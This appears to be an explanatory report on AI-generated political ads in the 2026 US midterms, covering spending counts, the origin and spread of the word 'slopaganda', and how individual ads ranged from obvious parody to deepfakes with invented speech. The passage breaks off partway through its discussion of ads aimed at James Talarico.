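# "Slopaganda" and the range from obvious parody to realistic deepfake in 2026 US campaign ads

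## What counts as an AI-generated campaign ad, and how many ran in 2026?

In the months before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, candidates and their allies ran more than two hundred ads made wholly or partly with generative AI. Some were cartoons that nobody could mistake for real footage. Others showed lifelike versions of candidates saying things the real candidates had never said. "Slopaganda", a word from a 2025 philosophy paper, became a common label for all of these ads, although they often had little in common beyond the use of generative AI.

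An AI-generated ad is a political ad whose makers used AI tools to create or alter some or all of its pictures, video or voices. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a range of uses, from a generated handshake that replaces stock footage to the likeness of a candidate. A deepfake is AI-made video, image or audio that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. Any ad containing a deepfake is AI-generated, but an ad that uses AI only for a skyline or a crowd of imaginary voters does not contain a deepfake.

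State legislators mostly use the term "synthetic media" for images, audio or video created or manipulated with digital technology, including AI. Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, reported that sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, many requiring disclaimers on synthetic media published close to a vote. Such a disclaimer, also called a disclosure or AI label, is a notice in the ad that its makers used AI. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, describes a Texas Senate ad with a label that appears along the bottom of the screen twenty seconds in and reads, "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence."

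AI slop is cheap, mass-produced AI-generated material made with little care for quality or truth. Satire, which here includes parody, is exaggerated mockery whose makers expect the audience to recognise it as invented. Neither term describes a technique, so both can overlap with the terms above. A deepfake can be satire if the scene is absurd enough, but a carefully produced deepfake that fools people is hardly slop.

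### Who pays, and what AI changed

The politician who benefits from an AI-generated ad may not have paid for it, because party committees and outside groups buy political ads as well as candidates' own campaigns. The outside groups are mainly political action committees (PACs), which collect money from donors and spend it on races under looser rules than campaigns face. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university group that tracks US political advertising, found that outside groups spent $394 million on ads in Senate races between January 2025 and mid-June 2026, while candidates spent $210 million. In races for governor, candidates spent about twice as much as outside groups.

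Political ads used invented scenes long before generative AI. A campaign that wanted to show its opponent in bad company could hire an actor, commission a cartoon or doctor a photograph. Generative AI made convincing scenes cheaper and faster to produce. An ad-maker can now turn a written description and some pictures of the opponent into a clip without a camera crew, set or performer. Voice tools can imitate the opponent from recordings of their speech. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) described attack ads that put candidates in compromising and fictitious situations as already "everywhere" by June. Bonn (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads*, called the new ads "cheaper, stranger, and harder for voters to spot".

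Speed probably matters as much as cost, because election dates are fixed. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, notes that campaigns and ad-makers work under tight deadlines and cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 83 percent of political professionals used AI tools at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Much of that use never appears on screen, because consultants also use AI to draft scripts, analyse data and write fundraising emails.

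### How the Wesleyan Media Project counts

Nobody keeps an official register of AI-generated ads. Nearly all the figures newspapers quoted through 2026 come from the Wesleyan Media Project, directed by Erika Franklin Fowler of Wesleyan University, Michael Franz of Bowdoin College and Travis Ridout of Washington State University.

The project's researchers follow news reports about AI in ads, search for ads that carry an AI label, and add ads that AdImpact, a commercial ad-tracking firm, has reported as containing AI material. Student coders, who already watch political ads for the project, flag any that appear to contain AI material, and the project's team confirms or rejects each flag. The list covers ads on broadcast television, on streaming services watched through a television set, and online.

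For each ad on the list, the project uses AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent to place it before viewers. These estimates do not reflect AI's savings in production, so a clip that cost almost nothing to make can still show several hundred thousand dollars in television spending. An AI video that a campaign only posts to its own followers costs nothing to place, so it adds nothing to a spending total, however many people watch it.

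The Wesleyan Media Project calls all of its totals undercounts because no federal rule requires a label, and an unlabelled ad gets onto the list only if somebody notices the AI. When the project published its first count on May 28, Franz said that the team could catch "the obvious deepfakes" but missed less obvious uses (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). By October, Fowler was making a similar point about ads already on the list. *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026) repeats Fowler's remarks to the *New York Times* that some of them used AI in ways a viewer could hardly detect without the label.

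Meta's and Google's public archives of political ads make it hard to count ads that use AI. In CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, researchers at New York University describe searching these archives by hand for a small grey line that reads "digitally created". They tried exporting the ads to search them by keyword, but the exported data left the labels out. The archive they built eventually contained 71 examples of AI use.

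An undercount of this kind over-represents conspicuous ads, meaning those that carry a label, made the news or show a famous person doing something outlandish. It is likely to miss an AI-generated handshake, or a realistic fake that no reporter or coder questioned.

### The totals

The first count, in May, found 33 ads and $19.7 million in spending. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), published on September 4, raised the total to 164 ads and just under $80 million. By October 11, the total had reached 220 ads in 34 states and more than $137 million. The project had identified less than $50,000 in spending for the whole 2024 election cycle, the two years up to that year's national election.

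*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the vote, gives a final spending figure and credits Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute. The short item does not name who did the counting, but it puts the sum at more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. That fits the project's figure for 2024, so the $187 million is very probably the project's running total.

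| Count | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads without an AI label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 52% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 69% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 73% | Greenwood |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90% (see below) | not given | not given | Deck |

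Some of this growth comes from better searching. In May the project had just begun coding ads, and the team was looking mainly for labels, news stories and deepfakes. By September it was also looking for AI visuals in general, and some of the ads it added over the summer may have run unnoticed in the spring. But most of the rise looks real. Twenty of the 33 ads in the May count had first aired since the beginning of April, and in October Ridout told Dale Leal that the team was adding new ones "virtually every day". The contrast with 2024 would disappear only if the project had missed an enormous amount of advertising that year.

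Republican sponsors dominated at every date, more so in spending than in number of ads. In October they accounted for 81 percent of the ads and 88 percent of the spending. Independent candidates and issue groups sponsored the ads that belonged to neither party. Deck's 90 percent, which the item gives as a share of ads, is hard to reconcile with the October count. For the Republican share to rise from 81 to 90 percent in about three weeks, the list would have had to gain roughly 200 ads, all of them Republican. The figure is probably a share of spending, which would have had to rise only from 88 percent.

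Republicans outspent Democrats on advertising of all kinds in 2026, but only by $5.51 billion to $5.11 billion (Greenwood, 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*), so a bigger budget explains very little of the gap. In an interview with Rogelberg, Ridout attributed the gap to Republicans' friendlier view of the technology. Campaigns are slow to adopt new tools because they worry about how their own voters will react, and Republican campaigns had less to worry about because Donald Trump and other party leaders openly supported the AI build-out. In the consultants' survey, more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI daily, which fits this explanation but does not show whether the consultants' habits or the voters' tolerance came first.

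The share of ads without a label rose from about half to almost three quarters. The project began partly by searching for labels, so labelled ads were well represented on its short early list. As coders got better at spotting unlabelled AI, the unlabelled share was bound to rise, though campaigns may also have become less candid. The same reasoning about the search method suggests that October's 73 percent is too low, because most of the ads the project still hasn't found have no label. Average spending was also higher on unlabelled ads. In September they made up 69 percent of the list and 78 percent of the spending, or roughly $550,000 per ad, compared with $345,000 per labelled ad.

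### A small share of a very large total

Wilkins reported in October that AI-generated ads made up nearly a quarter of all spending on midterm advertising. That share is about ten times too high. Wilkins divided the project's mid-October count of $137 million in AI ad spending by $565 million, a total from the project's early March release that covered only House and Senate races. By October, total spending was many times larger, and the AI count also included ads in governor's races.

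The project's own totals give a very different answer, with AI accounting for about 1 to 3 percent of spending. Spending on congressional and governors' races was just under $2 billion when the first AI count appeared in May, which makes the AI share about 1 percent. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* put the total at almost $3 billion through August 9. September's AI figure of $80 million is a little under 3 percent of that, a slight overstatement because the AI figure is almost four weeks more recent. The total passed $7 billion by October 29, according to the project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), and the AI figure of $137 million is about 2 percent of that.

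Greenwood reports that AdImpact's final total for the cycle is more than $12 billion, the first time a midterm has cost more than the presidential cycle before it. The $187 million is about 1.6 percent of that. AdImpact's total includes about $3 billion for down-ballot contests, where AI-generated ads may have been rarer. House, Senate and governors' races alone cost about $8.4 billion, which would make the share 2.2 percent. The AI count is too low, so the true share must be higher than either figure, but for it to be a quarter, the project would have to have missed more than 90 percent of the spending on AI-generated ads.

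So a typical voter did not see many AI-generated ads, or at least not many that anyone could recognise. We can't infer much from this about the ads' effect in a particular race, where one ad with a few hundred thousand dollars behind it can reach a good part of the electorate.

Even with better detection, the count would show only whether an ad's makers used AI, not whether they deceived anyone. Voters object to some uses of AI more than others. In a survey that Greenwood cites, conducted by the consultants' association's foundation, 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, while 84 percent objected to an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate. The project counts either kind of ad as one ad, just as it does a cartoon no one could believe, a realistic fabricated confession,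 or an ad whose only artificial element is a generated handshake.

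## Where does the word "slopaganda" come from, and does it fit campaign ads?

*Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) gave the word "slopaganda" its present meaning in March 2025, about twenty months before the 2026 midterm vote. Michał Klincewicz works on computational cognitive science at Tilburg University, Mark Alfano is a philosopher at Macquarie University, and Amir Ebrahimi Fard is an independent researcher.

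Klincewicz and colleagues published the paper in *Filosofiska Notiser*, a philosophy journal, in April 2025. That same month, Skelly (2025) reported Alfano's account of it for Macquarie's magazine in *'Slopaganda' and its potential to upend elections on a knife edge*. By June, a media research centre in Sydney was having "a good chortle" over the new word, according to UTS's *Slopaganda a new word for AI spin* (2025). However, a later date is widely cited. When Oxford University Press made "slopaganda" its word of the year on December 1, 2026, Heaton (2026), in *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026*, wrongly placed the paper at "the end of 2025". The Associated Press repeated the error in ABC News' *'Slopaganda' is Oxford's word of the year, reflecting concerns about AI content* (2026).

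The word "slopaganda" is much older than its modern sense. According to Oxford University Press' *Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026), the earliest evidence comes from the 1920s, when "slop" meant unappetising mush and "slopaganda" was a dismissive name for something badly made or thoughtless. In 1925, the contents list of the American weekly *The Pathfinder* used it to refer to Hollywood gossip. The modern sense seems more likely to be a reinvention than the revival Heaton takes it to be. By Skelly's account, people only began calling AI-generated junk "slop" in 2024, and anyone who wanted to combine that with "propaganda" would have arrived at the same blend.

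### What the 2025 paper argues

Klincewicz and colleagues begin by applying the slogan "knowledge is power", usually credited to Francis Bacon, to groups. A group bases its decisions on the information around it, so anyone who can shape that information can shape the decisions or, in effect, make them for the group. Alfano, Klincewicz and Ebrahimi Fard (2026) call misinformation, disinformation and propaganda "hostile scaffolds" in *Slopaganda*, a set of lecture slides from May 2026. In the philosophy of mind, a scaffold is something outside the head that people use to think, such as a notebook or a map. A hostile scaffold serves someone else's interests and harms those of the person using it, like a map that a shopkeeper has redrawn so that every road leads past the shop.

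The definition combines AI slop with propaganda. Slopaganda is "unwanted AI-generated content" spread "to manipulate beliefs to achieve political ends".

This definition does not require falsehood, which is the main difference from misinformation. Misinformation is false whatever its author intended, and disinformation is false on purpose. Propaganda is defined by its aim, so a true statement can serve as propaganda if somebody selects and repeats it to manipulate people. Likewise, an AI-generated clip can be slopaganda even if every word in it is accurate.

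Slopaganda differs from older propaganda in scale, scope and speed. In 1940, a government needed artists and printers to make posters, and it had to show much the same poster to everyone. With generative AI, a small team can produce thousands of items, tailor them to particular audiences and respond to an event while people are still talking about it.

The paper's leading example of scale is News Corp Australia, which was producing 3,000 "local" AI-generated stories a week, according to a *Guardian* report. This is a rather weak example of propaganda, because a local story doesn't become propaganda just because software wrote it, but it does show that a large publisher could already produce slop in those quantities. Anyone who wanted to use the same system for political ends would only need to give it different instructions.

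Klincewicz and colleagues also discuss some one-off fakes associated with Donald Trump and Elon Musk. They do not count these as slopaganda, though most people would consider them obvious cases. This exclusion matters a good deal for campaign ads, but it has since been largely overlooked.

Part of the argument is psychological. Social media companies make money by holding people's attention, so their systems promote whatever holds it. People attend more readily to bad news than to good (negativity bias), more readily accept what fits their existing views (confirmation bias), and tend to remember emotional material. Nasty stories about people the audience already dislikes therefore have an advantage. A producer who can make hundreds of them for almost nothing doesn't need most of them to succeed.

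People who make attack ads would recognize these mechanisms. Klincewicz and colleagues draw on existing research in cognitive science and did not test slopaganda on an audience, so their paper gives a reason to expect an effect but doesn't estimate its size. Not all of the mechanisms require viewers to believe the material is real. A person can dislike a politician a little more after seeing a cartoon. The 2025 definition mentions only beliefs, so it fits this case awkwardly. The 2026 slides address this with a "tentative definition" in which propaganda manipulates beliefs "and other attitudes".

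Alfano and colleagues sort their remedies into psychological, technological and political-economic, which roughly means working on the audience, the tools, or the money and power behind the content. The economic remedies would probably do less about campaign ads than about ordinary slop. A page that publishes slop to make money from clicks has no reason to continue once the money stops, but a political action committee doesn't expect its ads to make money and will keep buying airtime as long as it thinks they win votes.

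### How the word reached the midterms

Alfano connected "slopaganda" with elections from the start. Skelly's April 2025 article discusses how persuasive AI-generated disinformation might affect election campaigns, so journalists were not stretching the term when they applied it to the midterms. At first, though, the word became known more through a war than through any election.

In April 2026, Axios' *The first AI-era war is a "slopaganda" battle to control memes* described AI clips and images that circulated during the US-Iran war, including a rapping Lego man who mocked Trump's trade policy and a picture of Trump as a Christ-like healer. It defined slopaganda as viral, low-cost AI content that is easy to share. Alfano and Klincewicz wrote about the same material for *The Conversation*, under a headline about both countries "flooding the zone", and Klincewicz discussed it on KQED's *Iran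 is winning the slopaganda war*. Quantity was still central to the idea, although the famous items were now individual memes that millions of people saw.

Salon's *AI is breaking our political reality*, a commentary published just after the Kentucky primary of May 19, took the word from a *Guardian* article by Alfano and Klincewicz. In Salon's paraphrase, they argued that slopaganda works because its look bypasses reasoning and acts directly on the emotions. As examples of what they meant, Salon gave Trump's own posts, such as a video in which Trump, as a fighter pilot, dumps waste on protesters. If the paraphrase is fair, the two philosophers were by then using the word more loosely, since these posts closely resemble the one-off fakes that the 2025 paper left out.

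Salon then applied the word to paid advertising, including a super PAC's AI-generated video that showed the Kentucky congressman Thomas Massie in a "throuple" with two Democratic congresswomen. Massie complained that the ad's makers hoped older voters would not realise it was an AI-generated lie. Salon's use of "slopaganda" therefore covered both ads that might deceive viewers and posts that almost nobody could mistake for real footage.

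By October the meaning was wider still. In *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*, a *Washington Post* story, Shuham (2026) reported that critics used the word for "various forms of synthetic political messaging". Shuham kept some distance from the word and then said that recent advances also let campaigns make "compelling, lifelike" ads, seemingly implying that it suited those less well. A week later, in *Vermont's 'slopaganda' problem*, for the news site VTDigger, Flavin (2026) defined it as AI-generated political content and linked to a paper in the research repository SSRN. The Vermont material was mostly satire, and Flavin called it ridiculous while reporting, in the same sentence, that people worried about it. Neither definition still required the content to be unwanted or produced in large amounts.

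Heaton reports that the word's relative frequency rose by 1,300 percent in a year, to about fourteen times its earlier level. The starting frequency must have been very low, because the word's modern sense was only months old. Inquisitr's *Oxford names 'slopaganda' its 2026 Word of the Year* (2026) attributes the rise to coverage of the midterms. Oxford's announcement does not give this explanation, and the Iran war had already put the word in headlines six months before the October stories. The midterms were probably one cause among several.

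Oxford defines slopaganda as low-quality propaganda made with generative AI and spread widely online, mainly through social media. The definition leaves open whether the content looks real, and Heaton writes that it can have influence whether it is plausible or obviously fake. In the same announcement, Casper Grathwohl, the president of Oxford Languages, used the word more narrowly. He said deepfakes are meant to deceive, whereas slopaganda often shows absurd images that provoke a deep-rooted reaction, such as armed Canada geese with human hands marching on Lake Ontario. *Feed them slop* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of Cultural Studies*, similarly distinguishes slopaganda from deepfakes that lure viewers into mistaking them for reality. Under that narrower usage, Salon's worry about Massie's older voters would not be about slopaganda.

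### Do the ads have the features of slopaganda?

Shuham opens with an ad from the Ohio Senate race, so it is a useful test of whether the word fits. In the ad, the narrator says "Party's over, Sherrod" over footage of a lifelike artificial version of Sherrod Brown, the Democratic former senator trying to return to the Senate. He lingers at the end of a birthday party, stabbing at a half-finished cake. A Republican super PAC ran the ad.

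The ad is AI-generated and has a political purpose, so it meets those two conditions. It is also unwanted in the sense that viewers did not ask for it, but the same is true of every other commercial in the break, so this part of the definition does little to separate AI-generated ads from advertising in general. It worked better for slop on social media, where junk replaces things people came to read.

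Campaign ads differ most clearly from slopaganda in volume. At 3,000 items a week, News Corp Australia would have matched the 220 AI-generated ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's October list in about half a day. *Slopaganda* (2026), a sociology article subtitled *How AI-Generated Noise Is Reconfiguring the Digital Infosphere*, treats the mass dissemination of low-effort content as a defining feature. A television ad also reaches a mass audience, but its sponsor makes one item and pays to show it many times, as campaigns have done since the 1950s. The 2025 paper excludes one-off fakes, so the Brown ad on its own would almost certainly fall outside its definition.

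Besides running paid ads, candidates can post as many AI-generated clips and images as they like to their own accounts. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) aims to estimate this wider output across media and platforms, and cites scholars who think AI in elections is often used more to spread propaganda at scale than to deceive. Candidates' AI posts are much closer to slopaganda than anything on television. They can also be aimed at small groups, while everyone watching a station sees the same broadcast ad.

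Campaign ads are only partly cheap in the way slop is. Slop costs little to make or distribute, which is why its makers can be so careless with it. The Brown ad was presumably quick and inexpensive to make, like slop, but placing an ad is expensive. The sponsors on the October list had spent more than $600,000 per ad on average, and nobody spends that much on an ad they don't care about.

Paid political ads in the United States usually name their sponsor, while slop often circulates without any clear origin. Knowing the sponsor makes an ad somewhat easier to answer. But when Brown's spokesperson complained about false advertisements with fake images, the campaign of Brown's opponent, Jon Husted, declined to comment on ads from outside groups. Viewers may also see a committee's name on the screen without knowing who is behind it.

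Polish is harder to judge, because "low-quality" can refer to the workmanship or to the content. The Brown ad is well made. Michael Franz of the Wesleyan Media Project, who has studied political advertising since 2000, thought it showed how much a campaign could do by placing an opponent in a scene that makes its message clear. The ad could still be called slop on the grounds that leftover cake tells voters nothing about Brown's record. That would return to the 1920s sense of the word, something that lacked thought. But this definition would also cover plenty of ads with human actors, so it wouldn't depend on the use of AI.

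The clearest similarity between the ads and slop is that it doesn't matter whether the scenes they show took place. The super PAC would have gained nothing by finding a real party. But the same is true of satire and a good deal of older advertising. Rahmanan (2026), in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, recalls Lyndon Johnson's 1964 *Daisy* ad, in which a small girl picks the petals off a flower until a nuclear explosion fills the screen. Rahmanan still thinks the 2026 ads are new in following the logic of memes, in which a more absurd premise attracts more attention, and getting people to watch and share may matter as much as changing their minds. This is the attention economy described in the 2025 paper, and in this respect "slopaganda" suits even some of the expensive ads.

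### A name for something real, or an insult?

The best argument for keeping the word "slopaganda" is that it covers fakes whose makers are happy for everyone to know they are fake, which a vocabulary built around deception leaves out. For years, people who worried about AI in politics worried mainly about being fooled. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with defenders (fact-checkers, journalists and officials) in Taiwan and India, and with Indian creators, including influencers, political consultants and advertisers. It found that the term "deepfakes" disproportionately shaped what defenders expected and therefore which countermeasures they put first. Yet deception was not the main reason people used AI. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious because that lowered their legal and reputational risk.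 "Slopaganda" gives people a way to talk about such material and ask whether it does harm.

Randall Harp, a philosopher at the University of Vermont whom Flavin interviewed, explains the possible harm by comparison with fashion magazines. Their readers know the pictures are manipulated, he says, but seeing so many of them still changes how people think about themselves. The comparison is a good one, but it depends on people seeing many such images, so it applies better to someone whose social media feed is full of political clips than to a television viewer who sees an occasional AI-generated ad among hundreds of ordinary ones.

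One objection to the word is that "slop" condemns an ad's quality and "propaganda" its motive, so anyone who calls an ad slopaganda judges it before describing what is in it. Shuham accordingly attributes the term to critics. Republican sponsors made most of the AI-generated ads, so in practice the insult falls mostly on one party. Salon's commentary says that Republicans have led in producing slopaganda. That may well be true, but the word is more useful for making that criticism than for finding out what each ad did.

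The more serious complaint is that "slopaganda" covers very different things. Shuham's examples of AI in political messaging include candidates in superhero costumes, Trump with a rifle in a foxhole, whole societies of Lego figures, and opponents saying things they never said. Only the last fabricates a real person's speech. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive examples make up only a fraction even of political deepfakes, so a label that also covers cartoons will include a still smaller proportion of frauds. Using one word for both gives satirists some of the blame that belongs to forgers. It may also help forgers, since a realistic fake is easier to pass off as a joke when the public already groups the two together. When Texas lieutenant governor Dan Patrick's campaign posted a convincing fake of his opponent cheering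 for taxes, a spokesperson called such videos parodies. "Parody" is a flattering word for the video and "slopaganda" an insulting one, but neither tells voters which parts were made up.

The word "slopaganda" seems worth keeping for what it first described, cheap AI-generated political content in large quantities, but it seems a poor choice for a single well-made commercial. Daepp and colleagues suggest more modest terms that sort content by whether its use of AI is obvious or hidden, and whether it promotes or attacks someone. A candidate in a superhero costume is obvious and promotional, while an AI-generated handshake is hidden and promotional. The Brown ad is plainly an attack. Whether it is obvious depends on how many Ohio viewers noticed that the man eating the cake was not Sherrod Brown, which would take a survey to find out.

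## How far did the ads range from cartoon to fabricated speech?

News coverage of the midterms usually placed AI-generated ads on a range from cartoons to forgeries. The Texas Tribune (2026) reviewed five months of Facebook and YouTube ads from candidates for high-profile offices in the state's March primaries, and wrote that campaigns' use of AI ranged "from animated satire to sophisticated deepfakes". Shuham described a similar range in the autumn, from cartoonish satire to deepfakes meant to fool viewers.

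This summary is reasonable, but it implies that ads with more realistic pictures are more deceptive, and many of the 2026 ads don't fit that pattern. One of the most lifelike ads shows a candidate reading posts he really wrote. Another shows the same candidate singing in a dress. Hardly anyone would mistake it for real footage, but the lyrics misstate his position on medical treatment for children. At least four things can vary separately: whether the picture looks real, whether the scene could have happened, whether viewers can see an AI label, and whether the words are real, altered or invented.

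People easily confuse a realistic picture with a believable scene. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI satire was new in its scope, scale and speed, and "maybe the realism", but he immediately called realism "a weird sort of concept" for things that are obviously fake. The concept makes more sense if it refers only to the picture. A viewer can find an image of a governor robbing a bank visually convincing and still know that the robbery never happened.

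An ad's words need to be checked separately from its pictures because a fake picture can accompany a real quotation. A viewer who spots the fake still can't tell from that whether the candidate said the words, or said something similar with a different meaning.

Labels vary too. Some of the ads below have a label at the start, some have one at the end, and one ad has a faint mark in a corner. The labels that reporters quote all describe the pictures or the ad as a whole, without identifying which sentences the candidate really said.

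### Obvious or hidden, flattering or hostile

The two distinctions that Daepp and colleagues draw, between obvious and hidden uses of AI and between promotional and derogatory portrayals, offer a more careful way to sort such material. Together they give four types:

- A "soft fake" is obvious and promotional. Indian influencers put the prime minister, Narendra Modi, into religious imagery and onto the body of a dancing rapper.
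- An "auth fake" is hidden and promotional, and the politician has authorised it. Campaigns in India dubbed candidates' speeches into languages the candidates had not used.
- A "deep roast" is obvious and derogatory. One put the faces of two opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene in which the characters bemoan their failures.
- A "deep fake", in this scheme, is hidden and derogatory, such as a speech altered to include controversial statements.

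The last definition is much narrower than the usual one. Most people would call a lifelike AI video of a candidate singing in a dress a deepfake, but Daepp and colleagues would probably call it a deep roast.

Creators sometimes disclosed their use of AI with a watermark or label, but more often they relied on a cartoonish or exaggerated look to make it obvious. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team made one image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that nobody would take it for a photograph. He thought the people it was aimed at didn't care whether it was real because the message had got through, though this is his opinion of his own work and not a measurement.

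Fear of the law was one reason to be open. A deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna had caused an outcry in India, and Modi said such fakes should be banned. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who ran an AI video company, thought his business was finished. He and other technologists published a pledge to be transparent, and he began visibly watermarking his work. Reputation was the other reason. Balram Vishwakarma, who had built a marketing firm on the success of his Instagram page, said nobody in his small industry would hire him again if they caught him doing something shady.

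These pressures only work on people with a reputation to lose. Daepp and colleagues found that anonymous troll groups, and content farms that can rename an account and start again, had much less to fear. The 2026 US examples give little support to the idea that candidates would therefore be more open about their fakes than outside groups, some of which exist for a single race. Two of the most lifelike ads came from the campaigns of Texas's attorney general and lieutenant governor, while a super PAC's ad in Kentucky opened with a notice that it was AI-made satire. The sample is tiny and consists of ads that made the news. Still, American politicians apparently didn't feel the pressure that Indian creators described, and they had less reason to because no federal law covers AI in campaign ads.

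The split between obvious and hidden also has a weakness here, because an ad can be obvious in one respect and hidden in another. The table below therefore treats picture, scene, words and label separately.

| Ad | Sponsor and date | Lifelike picture? | Scene | Words | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer Pratt as Batman | Pratt and fans, by June 2026 | No | Outlandish | not reported | not reported |
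| Jasmine Crockett and Donald Trump as babies | Diaper Diplomacy, shared by Crockett, December 2025 | No | Outlandish | Scripted | On YouTube |
| John Cornyn dancing with Crockett | Ken Paxton, mid-January 2026 | No | Unlikely | Paxton's post quotes both | At the end |
| Sherrod Brown at a birthday party | Republican super PAC, April 2026 | Yes | Everyday | Other people talk about Brown | not reported |
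| Thomas Massie in a "throuple" | Super PAC, before the May 19 primary | Yes | Unlikely | not reported | At the start |
| James Talarico singing | Citizens for Sanity, June 2026 | Yes | Outlandish | Invented, with one real remark behind them | not reported |
| Vikki Goodwin cheering for taxes | Dan Patrick, by mid-September 2026 | Yes | Everyday at first | Invented | not reported |
| Talarico reading old posts | National Republican Senatorial Committee, March 11, 2026 | Yes | Everyday | Real posts, invented comments | Faint mark in a corner |
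| Talarico rewriting Genesis | Paxton, early September 2026 | Yes | Outlandish | Real remarks, combined and altered | Small text after 20 seconds |

### Cartoons and near-cartoons

The videos for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, are at the cartoon end of the range. The Donut's *AI deepfakes gain popularity ahead of the midterms* (2026) describes Pratt as Batman, battling an incumbent who appears as the Joker. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) uses the Pratt ads as its example of political AI that works more like a meme than a deepfake. It isn't always clear that the videos were ads. Fans made many of them without the campaign, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, and Pratt then shared many of those on his own pages. A candidate who does this benefits from the video without having commissioned it, and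 can presumably disown it later if viewers react badly.

Candidates from both parties used cartoons. On December 11, 2025, Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman then running for the Senate in Texas, posted a video in which she appears as a baby and accuses a baby Donald Trump of rigging Texas elections. Diaper Diplomacy, a YouTube channel that depicts public figures as children, made the video. The campaign of John Cornyn, the Republican senator defending the seat, used images of James Talarico, another Democratic candidate, as a vampire called "Taxula", and of the former congressman Beto O'Rourke as "Franken-Beto", stitched together and powered by "California Mandates". These cartoons convey claims about policy, some of them no doubt unfair, but don't present invented events as real.

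In mid-January, Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general who later beat Cornyn for the Republican nomination, posted a slightly more realistic video, which shows Cornyn dancing with Crockett. Two politicians could dance together, so the scene is more believable than a vampire, but the picture looks much less real than those in later ads. The Texas Tribune noted the dancers' unnatural movements and the people without faces behind them, and concluded that it "clearly looks like animation". The video acts out a metaphor from Paxton's accompanying post, which said that Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner" and that she had called him her "best partner" in the Senate.

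Crockett's campaign responded to the ad's argument, telling a local television station that the ad attacked her for working with the other party on opioids, fentanyl and hunger, work the campaign said most voters would appreciate. The campaign mentioned that the ad was AI-generated but did not complain that it would fool anyone. Targets of the more lifelike ads mostly responded quite differently.

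Cornyn's own attack on another rival, Congressman Wesley Hunt, is harder to place on this range. The video, posted on January 21, mocks Hunt as a "show dog" and carries no label. The Tribune's reporters saw hints of AI, including blurred signs, an oddly folded flag and an overly polished look. They also ran the video through detection software, which put the probability of AI at 99 percent, though they warned that such tools make mistakes. The mockery was obvious, but a voter could easily have missed the use of AI.

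### Lifelike people in scenes that never happened

The ad with Sherrod Brown at the birthday party attributes no quotation to him, as far as Shuham describes it. The fake Brown slips a noisemaker into his pocket while a woman at the kitchen counter tells her husband, "Ugh, he just won't leave." Brown had lost his Senate seat in 2024, so the party stands for his career. The ad is awkward to classify because the scene is so ordinary. Politicians do go to birthday parties, and a man eating cake gives viewers no reason to doubt the picture. Brown's spokesperson was right that the images were fake, but they illustrate an opinion about how long a politician should stay around, which viewers can dispute but can't really fact-check.

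A similar scene appeared in the race for governor of Maine, where an ad showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), Michael Franz cites this as an example of an "obvious" deepfake. It was obvious to people whose job was to look for AI in political ads, but a Maine voter who knew little about the candidate would have had to judge whether a Republican was likely to have posed with Obama and a pile of cash.

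The Massie ad uses a similar political metaphor but makes it personal. Massie was a Republican who had fallen out with Trump, and the ad used realistic-looking scenes to portray his alleged alliance with Democrats as a romance. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), the ad began with a notice that it was satirical and made with AI. This is the most prominent label of any ad in the table, but Massie still complained that the ad was meant to fool older voters. Viewers who started watching a few seconds late could have missed the notice.

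Dan Patrick's fake video of his Texas opponent, Democratic state representative Vikki Goodwin, is the plainest case of invented speech. Shuham describes the video as showing Goodwin in the crowd at a University of Texas football game, cheering, "Soda tax, brisket tax, happiness tax!" The frame then widens to show an oddly shaped football field. Some American cities do have a soda tax, and the brisket tax is a joke about Texas, so the first unmistakable sign of invention is probably the happiness tax, the last of the three. Goodwin called the video criminal and took it to the police. The posts later appeared to be gone from Patrick's X account, and Goodwin's communications director said this looked like an admission of guilt.

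Over several days in June, the conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated ads mocking Talarico, a state representative and Presbyterian seminarian who was by then the Democratic nominee for the Senate. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one in which a lifelike Talarico, dressed like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music*, sings a fifteen-second parody of "My Favorite Things" that lists "changing the gender of all your offspring" among his favourites. The Washington Examiner puts the cost of the campaign in six figures. By June 22 the group's AI ads had appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times.

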